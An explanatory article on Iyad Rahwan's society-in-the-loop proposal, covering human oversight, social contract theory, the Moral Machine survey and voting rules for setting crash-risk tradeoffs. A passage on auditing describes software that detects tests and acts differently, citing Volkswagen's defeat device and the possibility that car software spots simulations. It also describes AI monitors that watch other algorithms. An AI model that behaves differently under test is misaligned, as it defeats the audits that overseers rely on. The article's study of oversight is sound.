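# Society-in-the-loop and the algorithmic social contract

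## Human oversight of machines and the idea of a social contract

Society-in-the-loop is a proposal for governing algorithms that affect a whole society, such as the software that drives a fleet of cars or picks the news that millions of people read. The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan, then at the MIT Media Lab, put it forward in an online essay in August 2016 and in a longer article, *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017). Rahwan argued that society as a whole should negotiate the values such an algorithm serves and then monitor whether the algorithm complies with them. He called the resulting agreement an algorithmic social contract. It settles how much each party's interests count and who bears which burdens.

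Rahwan describes society-in-the-loop as a combination of two older ideas, human-in-the-loop control and the social contract. Human-in-the-loop control comes from engineering and concerns how a person supervises a machine. The social contract comes from political philosophy and concerns the reasons people have to accept rules that bind all of them.

### A person in the loop

A control loop is a cycle in which a machine measures something, compares the reading with a target, acts to reduce the difference and measures again. An aircraft's autopilot runs such a loop to hold a heading and an altitude. The pilot sets the targets, watches the instruments and takes the controls when something goes wrong. Engineers call this division of labour supervisory control and have studied it for decades. Rahwan quotes the engineer Thomas Sheridan's definition, in which the operator occasionally programs the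 computer and continually receives information from it, while the computer itself runs the control loop.

Human-in-the-loop control here means that a person monitors an automated system, can correct it and can be held responsible for it. The phrase has other uses. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three fields. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the person's responses become further training data. Anyone who marks an email as spam is in the loop in the machine-learning sense, because the filter learns from the click, but that person supervises very little.

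The human overseer has two functions. The first is to correct the system's mistakes. If a clerk mistypes an applicant's age and a credit-scoring system rejects an adult as too young to borrow, a loan officer who looks at the applicant's photograph can spot the mistake and override the rejection. The second is to be accountable. Rahwan reasons that a person who stands to bear the consequences of the system's mistakes has an incentive to keep them few, which gives the public some reason for trust. The accountable person may be close to the action, like a drone operator, or far from it, like the programmers who spend years developing a self-driving car. Rahwan sees no obvious alternative to a human in this role because nobody has yet found a way to punish an algorithm.

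European law draws on the same idea. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight, which includes the ability to watch for anomalies, interpret a system's outputs, and disregard or reverse them. An older provision, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which is naturally read as requiring a human to take part in the decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that these two requirements are very different. An official who approves every output without looking satisfies the natural reading of the GDPR but provides no oversight. A supervisor who takes no part in routine decisions, but who watches the system and can step in, may provide better oversight. Some writers describe such a supervisor as "on the loop", while Rahwan's use of "in the loop" covers both participation and supervision.

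A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows how both functions work in practice, and how the first can fail. An Uber test car was driving itself, with a human operator in the driver's seat, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, switched between the two several times, and settled on a bicycle. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

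The company had put the operator there to handle this kind of failure. She was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the collision and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it, and named her distraction as the probable cause. It also faulted the company for lacking adequate means of countering automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The accountability function took longer: prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

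### When people disagree about the goal

Apart from the operator's conduct, the Tempe car had a built-in braking delay. When its software detected an emergency, meaning a situation that called for unusually hard or sudden braking, it did not brake for one second. During that second, it checked whether the hazard was real and calculated another path, unless the operator took over. It did not alert her when the delay began. At 45 miles per hour, a car travels about 20 metres in one second. If the hazard persisted and hard braking could still prevent a collision, the car braked hard. If a collision had become unavoidable, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gradually rather than braking fully to reduce the impact.

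Uber's engineers had a reason for the delay. The system raised false alarms, they told the NTSB, and without the pause the car would have made extreme manoeuvres in response to hazards that did not exist. Sudden needless braking is a danger to the people inside a car and to anyone following it. Late braking is a danger to whoever is in front. The engineers had therefore chosen a point between two risks that fall largely on different people, and they had chosen it for every car of that model in the test fleet, since all of them ran the same system. An operator could brake in a particular emergency. She could not change the balance from the driver's seat, and her conviction years later did not settle where the balance ought to lie. (After the crash the company changed the design so that the car would also brake hard to soften an unavoidable collision.)

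A value tradeoff arises when a system can serve one value, or one group's interest, more fully only by serving another less. Rahwan uses speed limits to show that such tradeoffs are ordinary. A government could eliminate road accidents by setting the limit at zero, but then nobody could drive, so regulators look for a balance the public will accept and adjust it as they learn.

Self-driving cars raise the same question about passengers and pedestrians. Suppose that under one software setting for a large fleet, ten passengers and ten pedestrians die per billion miles driven. Under a second setting, which protects passengers more, seven passengers and fifteen pedestrians die. A buyer who thinks only of their family's safety will prefer the second setting, and a manufacturer who wants to sell cars has a motive to offer it. The five additional pedestrian deaths are what economists call a negative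 externality, a harm to third parties who had no part in the decision.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes software that plans a car's movements and can minimise risk from the viewpoint of any road user, including people outside the car. The paper reports that the risk from other road users' viewpoint generally differs from the risk from the car's, which makes the divergence of their interests measurable. A planner that minimises risk only for its own vehicle can therefore produce driving that is safe for the vehicle but neglects everyone else.

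If every car in the invented fleet had a conscientious human operator, the operators would have no malfunction to correct, because both settings work as their designers intended. The difference between the settings shows up only over hundreds of millions of miles, far more than any operator will drive, and most operators would never see a death under either one. Even an operator with the full statistics would need a standard for calling one setting an error, and the passengers and pedestrians disagree about that standard.

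This difficulty hardly arises in an aircraft, because everyone on board wants the plane to land safely. Rahwan describes human-in-the-loop control as suited to such "uncontested" and "common" goals. Correcting the mistyped age in the credit check is also a common goal, because an honest lender and an honest applicant both want the right figure. But they can disagree about how many bad loans a lender should risk in order to approve more borrowers, or what would count as treating two groups of applicants fairly. Programmers can express "fairness" in many different formulas, and satisfying one may mean giving up some of another. A loan officer can apply an answer to these questions, but the job doesn't give the officer authority to settle them on behalf of all borrowers.

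Rahwan's other examples are larger still: filtering algorithms that shape the political beliefs of millions of citizens, and algorithms that distribute work and resources across an economy. In each case, somebody must decide which values take priority and who gains or loses, and the organisation running the algorithm has a stake in the outcome.

Such decisions are also harder to inspect in a self-driving car than in a speed limit, which is one number on a sign. A self-driving system contains many design choices, any of which may shift risk from one group to another through a long chain of causes. A system that learns from experience may also drift away from the balance of risk its programmers intended. People therefore need to find out how the system distributes risk before they can negotiate over it.

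### What a social contract is for

Political philosophers have long asked how people with competing interests can live under common rules, and an old tradition answers with the idea of a contract. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, a social contract theory aims to show that the members of a society have reason to endorse and comply with its fundamental rules and institutions. Other moral theories have similar aims, but contract theorists hold that the rules are justified because the people who live under them would agree to them, each for their own reasons. They do not appeal to divine command or any other authority outside the agreement.

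The encyclopedia reduces the many versions of the social contract to one pattern. Certain choosers, in a certain setting, select certain rules, and their choice gives real people a reason to accept those rules, to the extent that real people can share the choosers' reasons. Theories differ in how they specify the choosers, the setting and the rules. In the oldest modern version, the choosers are frightened people, the setting is life without government (which philosophers call the state of nature), and the rule is obedience to a ruler.

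Thomas Hobbes wrote his version of the social contract during the English Civil War and its aftermath. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that people without a common power to restrain them live in a war of everyone against everyone. Each person would therefore give up the right of self-government to a sovereign, on condition that everyone else did the same.

John Locke thought people had rights, and duties to one another, before any government existed. In *The Second Treatise on Government* (1690), he argued that people consent to be governed to secure their lives, liberties and possessions, and that a government that betrays this trust forfeits its power to the people.

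In "The Social Compact", a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau looked for a form of association whose members would obey only themselves and remain "as free as before". Rousseau's answer is that every member submits to the general will, the will of the community directed at its common good.

John Rawls revived the social contract tradition with *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He held that just principles are those that free and equal people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, wealth, social position or idea of a good life.

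As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, Hobbes and Locke used the social contract to ask which governments have legitimate authority, and Rousseau treated it as a point of view from which citizens and lawmakers should judge their laws. Rawls extended it to the way a society distributes income, opportunities and positions of power. When an algorithm divides crash risk among road users, people can likewise ask who has the authority to set it and whether the division is just.

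Theories of the contract also rely on two kinds of agreement. One is actual agreement, which is consent that real people have given, either expressly, as with a signature or a vote, or by their conduct. The idea of consent by conduct is older than the modern theories. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates reasons that he agreed to obey the laws of Athens by staying there when he was free to leave (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Contract Theory*). Chung and Schiff (2025) call these two forms explicit and tacit consent in *AI and the Social Contract*, which compares current AI governance with the classic theories.

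Hypothetical agreement is consent that people would give under specified fair or rational conditions, whether or not they have given it. A theorist can ask what citizens would accept as they are, or what they would accept if they were better informed and more impartial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary contract theorists ask the second question. They use the answer to find out what reasons people have, whereas people bind themselves by actually consenting, as they do by promising. Rawls called the agreement in his own theory "purely hypothetical". Earlier contract theorists are harder to classify because they wrote of consent as binding, yet Rawls read all of them as describing a hypothetical event.

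If the residents of Tempe had voted to admit Uber's test cars on stated terms, including the one-second delay, their vote would have been actual agreement. Someone appeals to hypothetical agreement by arguing that the residents would have accepted those terms if they had understood the risks and had not known whether they would be riding in the cars or crossing in front of them.

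## What the society-in-the-loop proposal says

Joi Ito, then the director of the MIT Media Lab, wrote about society-in-the-loop on his blog in June 2016, two months before Rahwan's essay appeared. Ito had first heard the phrase from Rahwan, who was describing a newly published survey. Rahwan and two colleagues had asked people what a self-driving car should do when every option would hurt somebody. Ito reasoned that if researchers understood the public's priorities, engineers could train machines to behave in ways that society would consider ethical.

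Ito applied the idea to courts. At a meeting of philosophers, clergy and technologists, some participants had proposed that machines take over decisions such as bail and parole, because machines might be more accurate than judges. A philosopher and several of the clergy replied that having a human judge mattered more to society than getting the correct answer. Ito saw two ways to meet this objection. A machine could advise a human judge, but experience in medicine and aviation suggested that people sometimes wrongly overrule machines, and a judge might also come to trust the machine and stop checking it. Alternatively, the public could train the machine, so that people felt it fairly represented their differing values.

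Ito compared a machine trained by the public with an ideal government, whose citizens feel informed and involved enough to let it use power on their behalf and to share responsibility for what it does. Nobody can read a machine-learning model the way a programmer reads a list of rules, so the public would also need ways to test and audit it. Ito wondered whether a public that controlled the behaviour of self-driving cars might accept responsibility for the damage they cause, which would ease a liability problem for the cars' makers.

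Rahwan's essay appeared on Medium on 12 August 2016. His longer article appeared online in *Ethics and Information Technology* on 17 August 2017 and in the journal's 2018 volume. The article shifts the emphasis from training machines to governing them. Rahwan compares society-in-the-loop to the relationship between a government and its citizens, and contrasts it with that between a drone and its operator.

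### The formula

Rahwan summarizes the proposal as "SITL = HITL + Social Contract", where SITL stands for society-in-the-loop and HITL for human-in-the-loop. In human-in-the-loop control, humans supervise the system. The social contract adds a standard for judging the system when the people it affects want different things.

To arrive at that standard, society has to decide how to resolve tradeoffs between values, such as security and privacy, or between rival notions of fairness. It also has to decide who receives the benefits and who bears the burdens. Rahwan's examples of this second decision are how to divide driverless cars' safety gains between passengers and pedestrians, and how much collateral damage, if any, is acceptable in autonomous warfare. Settling one question can leave the other open, since people may agree that safety matters more than speed and still disagree about whose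 safety the cars should protect.

Rahwan's account of the social contract emphasizes enforcement. People in small groups cooperate because they are helping relatives or expect others to return the favour. These motives work poorly among millions of strangers, so societies developed central authorities that enforce agreements and punish violators. On Rahwan's reading, Hobbes and his successors considered government legitimate because it makes cooperation among strangers possible. An algorithmic social contract on this model needs both terms and a way to enforce them.

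The proposal is modelled on democratic government, in which citizens say what they want through elections, opinion polls, civil society groups and the press. Officials govern, and citizens judge the results and can replace the officials. In the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Interview with Iyad Rahwan*, he described politics, the public sphere and constitutional rights as ways of negotiating the "utility function of society", meaning a shared measure of how good an outcome is. He wants similar channels between the public and any algorithm that governs an important part of people's lives, whether a government or a company runs it. Both regulation and industry standards would have to reflect the public's expectations.

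Rahwan identifies three gaps between this proposal and current practice. Society has trouble stating its values in a form that engineers can use, measuring and negotiating the harms that algorithms cause third parties, and verifying that algorithms comply. He lists existing work that might help with each and calls the list incomplete.

### Stating values so that engineers can use them

Rahwan traces the difficulty of stating values to a cultural divide between engineering and the humanities. Legislators, legal scholars and ethicists are good at seeing how a system might violate a right or a moral principle, but they do not always state their expectations in terms a designer can implement. For example, a programmer told that "cars must not sacrifice pedestrians to their passengers" still has to decide how much extra risk to a pedestrian counts as a sacrifice.

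Rahwan's suggested tools include value-sensitive design (a family of methods for bringing human values into the design of a technology) and crowdsourcing, which means collecting contributions from many people, usually online. In *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs*, Conitzer, Brill and Freeman (2015) proposed a system for setting exact rates of exchange between social harms. Their main example is how many bags of landfill trash are as bad as using one gallon of gasoline. Scientists can measure some of the effects, but the whole comparison probably has no objective answer, so the number must come partly from people's preferences. A government could use the number to set taxes on harmful activities, and well-meaning people could use it to see where their efforts would do the most good.

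Rahwan's own contribution is the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors to judge crash dilemmas and had collected over 30 million decisions by July 2017. He also suggests sentiment analysis, which uses software to estimate how people react when an AI system violates a moral norm, based on the wording of their social media posts. This needs no survey, but it captures only the people who post. Rahwan grants that these methods have limitations but recommends them for gauging how public attitudes change and whether people are ready to accept a new arrangement.

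### Measuring the costs and negotiating over them

Once people have said what they care about, somebody has to measure how much an algorithm harms each group, and the groups have to reach an agreement. Rahwan looks to computational social choice for ways to reach that agreement. This field studies algorithms that combine many people's preferences into one decision or divide resources fairly.

Conitzer and colleagues begin with a simple voting method, the median. An organiser lines up everyone's proposed number from lowest to highest and takes the middle one. An extreme answer can drag an average a long way but barely moves a median, so voters gain nothing by exaggerating. The method runs into trouble when people compare three harms instead of two. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with three voters:

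| | Gallons of gasoline as bad as clearing one acre of forest | Bags of trash as bad as using one gallon | Bags of trash as bad as clearing one acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Voter B | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Voter C | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| Median | 200 | 2 | 300 |

The medians are inconsistent even though each voter's figures are consistent. Voter A, for instance, equates an acre with 100 gallons and a gallon with two bags, which makes an acre equal to 200 bags. The median values are 200 gallons to an acre and two bags to a gallon, which implies 400 bags to an acre, but the median answer when voters are asked directly for the number of bags to an acre is 300. A government that relied on these figures could justify two different policies on forests.

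Whoever frames the questions also holds some of the power to set the terms, because the way a question is divided can change the answer. Suppose everyone agrees that a unit of gasoline adds one unit to global warming and one to energy dependence. One voter thinks the warming is as bad as two units of trash and the dependence as bad as one. Another voter thinks the reverse, and a third puts each at one. If the organiser asks about gasoline directly, the answers are three, three and two, and the median is three. If the organiser asks about each effect separately, the median is one for each, and gasoline comes out at two. Similarly, an agency that asked about pedestrian deaths and injuries separately might reach a different figure from one that asked about harm to pedestrians as a whole.

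Rahwan also describes a second way to reach a settlement, which is to work out the terms that rational people would accept. He cites an algorithm by the philosopher Derek Leben that selects the action people would choose if they did not know whether they would be the passenger or the pedestrian. The algorithm relies on this hypothetical agreement instead of the reported preferences that voting methods use. Rahwan presents the two approaches as alternatives without choosing between them.

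### Checking that algorithms comply

Rahwan argues that reading the source code of a modern machine-learning system reveals little about how the system will behave, because discrimination and similar faults often emerge from the interaction between the algorithm and its data. Society regulates people by observing what they do, without examining their brains, and Rahwan wants it to regulate algorithms the same way.

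The Tow Center's *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting* proposes that journalists infer how an algorithm operates by comparing what goes into it with what comes out. This method doesn't require companies to disclose their code, which they may treat as a trade secret. Disclosure may also overwhelm readers with complexity or help people manipulate the system.

Rahwan's example is *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013), for which Latanya Sweeney of Harvard searched for 2,184 racially associated names on two websites and examined the ads that Google's AdSense delivered. On the site that carried more AdSense ads, a black-identifying name was 25 per cent more likely to bring up an ad suggesting an arrest record. Such ads appeared whether or not the advertiser's database held an arrest record under that name. Sweeney could establish this disparity without seeing any code, but not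 its cause. The advertiser maintained that it had given Google the same ad text for groups of last names, regardless of first names. That left open the possibility that the advertising system was reproducing a bias in society.

Rahwan imagines a profession of algorithm auditors who would test algorithms against agreed standards. An auditor could submit sample job applications to a job-matching algorithm and see whether irrelevant details changed the results. Another could run a self-driving car's software in simulated traffic to see whether it protected passengers by shifting a disproportionate risk to pedestrians or cyclists.

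A simulated test can fail if the system detects it and behaves differently, as Rahwan illustrates with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company and its Audi and Porsche brands installed software in certain diesel vehicles that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level. US law calls such software a "defeat device". The agency's notice of violation, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists the inputs the software used to detect a test: steering wheel position, vehicle speed, engine running time and air pressure. These inputs closely matched the conditions of the official test procedure.

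A self-driving car's software might detect that it is in a virtual environment and behave differently there. Rahwan suggests that an unusually high proportion of ethical dilemmas could be the clue. Auditors need to test many dilemmas because real roads produce so few, but adding more makes the test less like a real road. Rahwan concludes that auditors must also monitor algorithms continuously in real conditions, both before and after certification.

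People cannot continuously monitor millions of cars unaided, so Rahwan turns to oversight programs, algorithms that watch other algorithms. The idea comes from *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), in which the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni point out that a learning system keeps changing after its launch and that no human can follow the changes in real time. They describe several kinds of "AI Guardians". An interrogator would investigate a failure, such as a series of drone crashes. An auditor would review decisions, such as the treatments recommended by a hospital's software. A monitor in a self-driving car would make sure that the car did not learn to speed by imitating human drivers. An enforcer would, for example, warn a military contractor about its weak computer security and, if the contractor ignored the warnings, alert its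 clients or suspend its clearance. A guardian can be simpler than the system it watches, as a circuit breaker is simpler than a house's wiring, provided that the system cannot find a way around it.

Rahwan adds the example of a program that measures a news filter's bias in real time and raises an alarm when the bias passes a threshold. Rahwan and the Etzionis differ on who should have the authority to make choices such as where to set that threshold. Etzioni and Etzioni give ultimate authority over AI systems to the people who build and employ them, since those people bear the responsibility. They consider it problematic to draw on a community's ethical views. For moral choices that the law leaves to individuals, they propose "ethics bots" that infer each owner's values from the owner's behaviour. If a car followed its owner's preferences about crash risk, the conflict between passengers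 and pedestrians would return. If the law governed crash risk instead, as the Etzionis could reply, the community would have to decide what the law requires, and Rahwan's contract is supposed to supply that decision.

### One tradeoff carried round the loop

In the talk *What Moral Decisions Should Driverless Cars Make?* (transcript, 2020), Rahwan explains why the interests of passengers and pedestrians are unlikely to balance by themselves. He compares public safety to a shared pasture. Each farmer gains a little by adding one more sheep, but if every farmer does so, they ruin the pasture. Car owners who put their own safety first are in the same position. They may not even make this choice themselves, because a car programmed to protect its passengers may learn to do so by putting pedestrians at slightly higher risk. Rahwan calls this the "tragedy of the algorithmic commons". The traditional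 remedy is for people to decide collectively on the outcome they want, then monitor and enforce it.

The invented fleet with two software settings illustrates how this might work. Per billion miles, ten passengers and ten pedestrians die under the balanced setting, and seven passengers and fifteen pedestrians die under the protective setting. Suppose people say in a public consultation that a car may protect its passengers, but not if too many others die as a result. That is too vague for an engineer to implement, so a regulator asks how many additional pedestrian deaths, starting from the balanced setting, would be acceptable for each passenger saved. The median answer is one. Safety researchers then measure the deaths under each setting and find that the protective setting leads to five more pedestrian deaths for three passengers saved, or about 1.7 per passenger, which exceeds the limit.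 The regulator writes the limit into a rule, manufacturers program their cars to comply with it, and auditors test the software before any car goes on sale.

Monitoring continues once the cars are on the road. Suppose that after a software update the rates move to eight passenger deaths and thirteen pedestrian deaths per billion miles. Compared with the balanced setting, three more pedestrians now die for every two passengers saved. This again exceeds the limit, so the regulator can order the manufacturer to correct the software. The change would be hard to detect over a single billion miles, because a difference of two or three deaths could easily be chance. Over ten billion miles, there would be about 130 pedestrian deaths instead of about 100, and auditors could be much more confident that something had changed. To act sooner, they would have to track more common events, such as cars passing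 very close to pedestrians, and show that these events predict deaths.

The public also responds to the rule itself. Rahwan reports in the talk that most people in his survey thought cars should minimise total harm, but they wanted to buy cars that would protect them no matter what. They opposed regulation requiring harm-minimising cars and said they would not buy cars under it. If a rule on crash risk kept enough people in more dangerous human-driven cars, it could cause more deaths than it prevented. A regulator who saw this would have reason to reopen the negotiation, perhaps accepting a less equal division of risk in return for fewer deaths overall. Rahwan said he had no final answer to this problem.

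### The limits of public control

A pilot can correct an autopilot within seconds, but a consultation, a new rule and a round of audits may take years. Rahwan accepts this difference, saying that society-in-the-loop looks more like public feedback on laws and regulations than like feedback on frequent small decisions. But he expects advances in data science to shorten the time between diagnosing a problem and adjusting policy. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly had already described a fast version of this cycle, which he called "algorithmic regulation". In it, regulators understand the outcome they want, measure in real time whether they are getting it, use algorithms that adjust to new data, and periodically check whether the algorithms are correct. Rahwan agrees with this description but adds that identifying and negotiating the desired outcome is itself a hard problem.

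People's values also change with the technology. Rahwan gives the example of privacy, where smartphones and the internet proved so useful that people came to accept intrusions they might once have refused. He warns that such changes can be irreversible. The cars in the invented fleet could therefore pass every audit while the public grew used to the risks they imposed. If a regulator then asked people again what they would accept, the cars would have partly shaped their answers.

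On a later project page, Rahwan describes a need to understand the limits of regulation, including whether over-regulating adaptive systems could backfire.

Rahwan takes a more basic doubt about the public's competence from the twentieth-century American journalist Walter Lippmann, who wrote that public opinion "does not reason, investigate, invent, persuade, bargain or settle". In Rahwan's account of the argument, no layperson can be fully informed about every policy question, and experts are laypeople outside their own fields. A doctor, for example, may know too little to weigh in on monetary policy. Lippmann therefore limited the public's role to checking the use of sovereign force, with help from experts, pundits and journalists who disagree with one another and make the issues easier to understand.

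Rahwan finds much merit in Lippmann's view but thinks he missed the public's second role, which is to shape moral values and norms. Experts can influence those values by supplying facts, for example about the benefits of exercise or recycling, but they cannot dictate what a society should value. Rahwan writes that the public's values "must influence the metrics" by which society judges the performance of experts and algorithms. Conitzer and colleagues consider a similar division of labour, in which experts teach voters the relevant facts and only the voters decide the tradeoff.

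For the cars, engineers and statisticians would find out how each setting affects passengers and pedestrians. The public would help shape the standard for how much a pedestrian's risk counts against a passenger's, but it would not review the software or rule on individual crashes. "Influence" is weaker than "determine", however, and Rahwan does not say how far a regulator may depart from the weighting the public prefers.

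## Surveying the public and aggregating its judgments into a rule

A regulator needs to know the public's preferences about crash risk before deciding whether to follow them. One way to learn them is preference elicitation, in which researchers ask people to judge specific cases or choose between them. An aggregation rule, such as a voting method, then turns the answers into one collective choice.

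In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (2020), Awad, Dsouza, Rahwan and colleagues argue for surveying the public about self-driving cars. They would leave the final decision to policy experts rather than a referendum, but they argue that the experts need the survey whether or not they follow public opinion. Experts who want to follow it must know what it is, and those who reject it will have to defend their choice to the people who disagree. Where the experts are split, public opinion could break the tie.

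One objection to surveys is that people often act differently than they say they would. Awad and colleagues reply that this matters little for self-driving cars, because a programmer, unlike a driver reacting on reflex in a crash, decides in advance and can have the car make the choice people favor when they have time to think.

Another objection is that a car will almost never have to choose whom to kill. Awad and colleagues answer that ordinary driving poses the same problem statistically, as in the invented fleet with its two software settings. Small decisions, such as how much room to give a cyclist, add up over millions of miles to a choice about who bears the risk. They concede that answers to all-or-nothing dilemmas do not settle the statistical question, but consider them a useful start.

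A formal rule for combining the answers treats every respondent's answers in the same way, and outsiders can check the result. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, add that such a rule yields a decision even where philosophers have disagreed for centuries. They also cite an earlier suggestion that individuals' moral mistakes may cancel out in the aggregate, so that the combined judgment could be better than any one person's. But this works only for mistakes that differ from person to person, so a prejudice that most respondents share will remain in the result.

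### What the Moral Machine measured

Rahwan and his colleagues launched the Moral Machine in June 2016. It had collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories by the time Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported the results in *The Moral Machine experiment*.

A visitor to the site sees a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car can stay on course or swerve, and either way it kills one group of characters and spares another. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. Each group has one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that include a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog.

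The dilemmas vary nine attributes. Six describe the characters: species (human or pet), number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three are whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and whether the car must swerve to spare them. In a session of 13 dilemmas, two focus on each of the six character attributes, with the other three attributes set at random. The remaining dilemma is entirely random.

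This randomisation lets the researchers isolate the effect of one attribute at a time. Over millions of dilemmas, old and young characters are in the car about equally often and cross illegally about equally often. If visitors still spare the young more often, age must be the reason.

Visitors strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for young characters than for old ones, so the younger group survived in about three decisions out of four. Visitors also favoured people crossing legally, women, fit people and people of high social status, though less strongly. They had a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. That preference suggests which way the public leans on the central conflict in the invented fleet, but a regulator cannot use it to determine how many passenger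 deaths would justify preventing one pedestrian death.

About 493,000 visitors also answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics divided people into groups with opposite preferences. Men and women, for example, both favoured sparing women, but women did so more strongly.

Countries differed more. The researchers took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, gave each one a score for each of the nine attributes, and used an algorithm to group countries with similar scores. Three clusters emerged:

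| Cluster | Examples | How its preferences differ |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Mostly between the other two on age |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Weaker preference for the young and for people of high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some places with French influence | Stronger preference for the young, women, fit people and people of high status; much weaker preference for humans over pets |

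The preferences for pedestrians and for people crossing legally were about equally strong in all three clusters.

Visitors chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of any country. Awad and colleagues describe them as probably close to the internet-connected, technology-minded people who might buy driverless cars early, and they warn policymakers not to treat the data as the final word. They defend the data by noting that the results follow known cultural patterns. Countries culturally closer to the United States gave answers more like those from the United States, and people in countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. These patterns are good evidence that visitors did not click at random, but weaker evidence that they represent their countries, because technology enthusiasts can share their country's culture and still differ from their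 neighbours. How far such preferences should guide policy, and how stable they are, are separate disputes.

### From past answers to new dilemmas

A car on the road will face situations that no visitor has judged, so Noothigattu, Rahwan and colleagues built a system that predicts how the public would vote on a new dilemma. They meant it for dilemmas that the car has no technical way to avoid and that the law does not settle. The system works in four steps.

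The first is to collect choices between pairs of outcomes. Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 such choices by 1,303,778 Moral Machine visitors.

The second step is to fit a model to each visitor's choices. The model describes an outcome by 23 features, including the number of characters of each type and whether they are passengers or pedestrians. It gives each feature a weight, and the weighted sum is the outcome's score. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model adds random noise to the scores. If one outcome scores *d* higher than another, the chance that the visitor chooses it is Φ(*d*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 50 per cent when *d* is zero and about 62 per cent when *d* is 0.3. The fitting procedure finds the weights that make the visitor's choices most probable.

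The third step averages all the visitors' weights into one summary model. In the fourth step, when a car faces a dilemma, the system uses that model to score each available outcome and chooses the one with the highest score.

In an invented public of two people, Anna's model gives 0.5 points for each life spared and adds 0.8 if the survivors are pedestrians. Ben's gives 0.7 points for each life and subtracts 0.2 if the survivors are pedestrians. The car can save either three passengers or two pedestrians. Anna would save the pedestrians, by 1.8 points to 1.5, and Ben would save the passengers, by 2.1 to 1.2. Averaging their weights gives 0.6 for each life and 0.3 for pedestrians, so the car saves the passengers, by 1.8 to 1.5.

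No vote takes place in this last step, but Noothigattu and colleagues prove that a vote would not change the result. They treat the summary model as describing a whole electorate, whose members' rankings differ only through random noise. For this electorate, the option with the highest summary score wins or ties for first place under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never makes an option lose because it gained support. Most common voting rules meet these conditions.

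Averaging loses some information. To measure the loss, the researchers compared the summary model's choices with the winners of a full vote among individual visitors' models, estimated by sampling. The two matched in 98.2 per cent of test dilemmas with two options and 95.1 per cent of those with ten.

This test shows that the summary is faithful to the individual models, but not that those models reflect people's actual preferences. Each visitor made only about 14 choices, which is little data for estimating 23 weights. In a simulation with simpler preferences, 30 choices per voter led to the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time, and 100 choices did so 92.4 per cent of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across so many people. Later researchers improved the predictions by using information from all visitors to estimate each visitor's model. A food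 charity that used a similar system asked some of its voters for as many as 100 choices.

The average also gives some people more influence than others. The model assumes the same amount of noise for everyone, so it can only represent a very consistent visitor by giving that person larger weights, which move the average further. If two visitors have the same priorities but one clicks more carelessly, the careless one can have less influence.

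### One electorate, three winners

The choice of voting rule doesn't matter in this system because the summary model represents people's opinions as varying randomly around a single average. Real populations may divide into camps, and then the rule can decide the outcome. Suppose 100 citizens rank three policies for the invented fleet: put passengers first, put pedestrians first, or cause the fewest injuries regardless of who is hurt.

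| Citizens | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Passenger priority | Fewest injuries | Pedestrian priority |
| 35 | Pedestrian priority | Fewest injuries | Passenger priority |
| 25 | Fewest injuries | Pedestrian priority | Passenger priority |

Plurality voting counts only first choices. Passenger priority wins with 40 votes, against 35 for pedestrian priority and 25 for fewest injuries.

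A runoff eliminates the "fewest injuries" policy because it has the fewest first choices. That policy's 25 supporters prefer pedestrian priority to passenger priority, so pedestrian priority wins the final round by 60 votes to 40.

The Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French scholar Jean-Charles de Borda, gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second and none for each third. Fewest injuries wins with 40 + 35 + 50 = 125 points, ahead of pedestrian priority with 70 + 25 = 95 and passenger priority with 80.

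Pairwise majority voting compares the policies two at a time. Fewest injuries beats passenger priority by 60 to 40 and pedestrian priority by 65 to 35, so it wins again.

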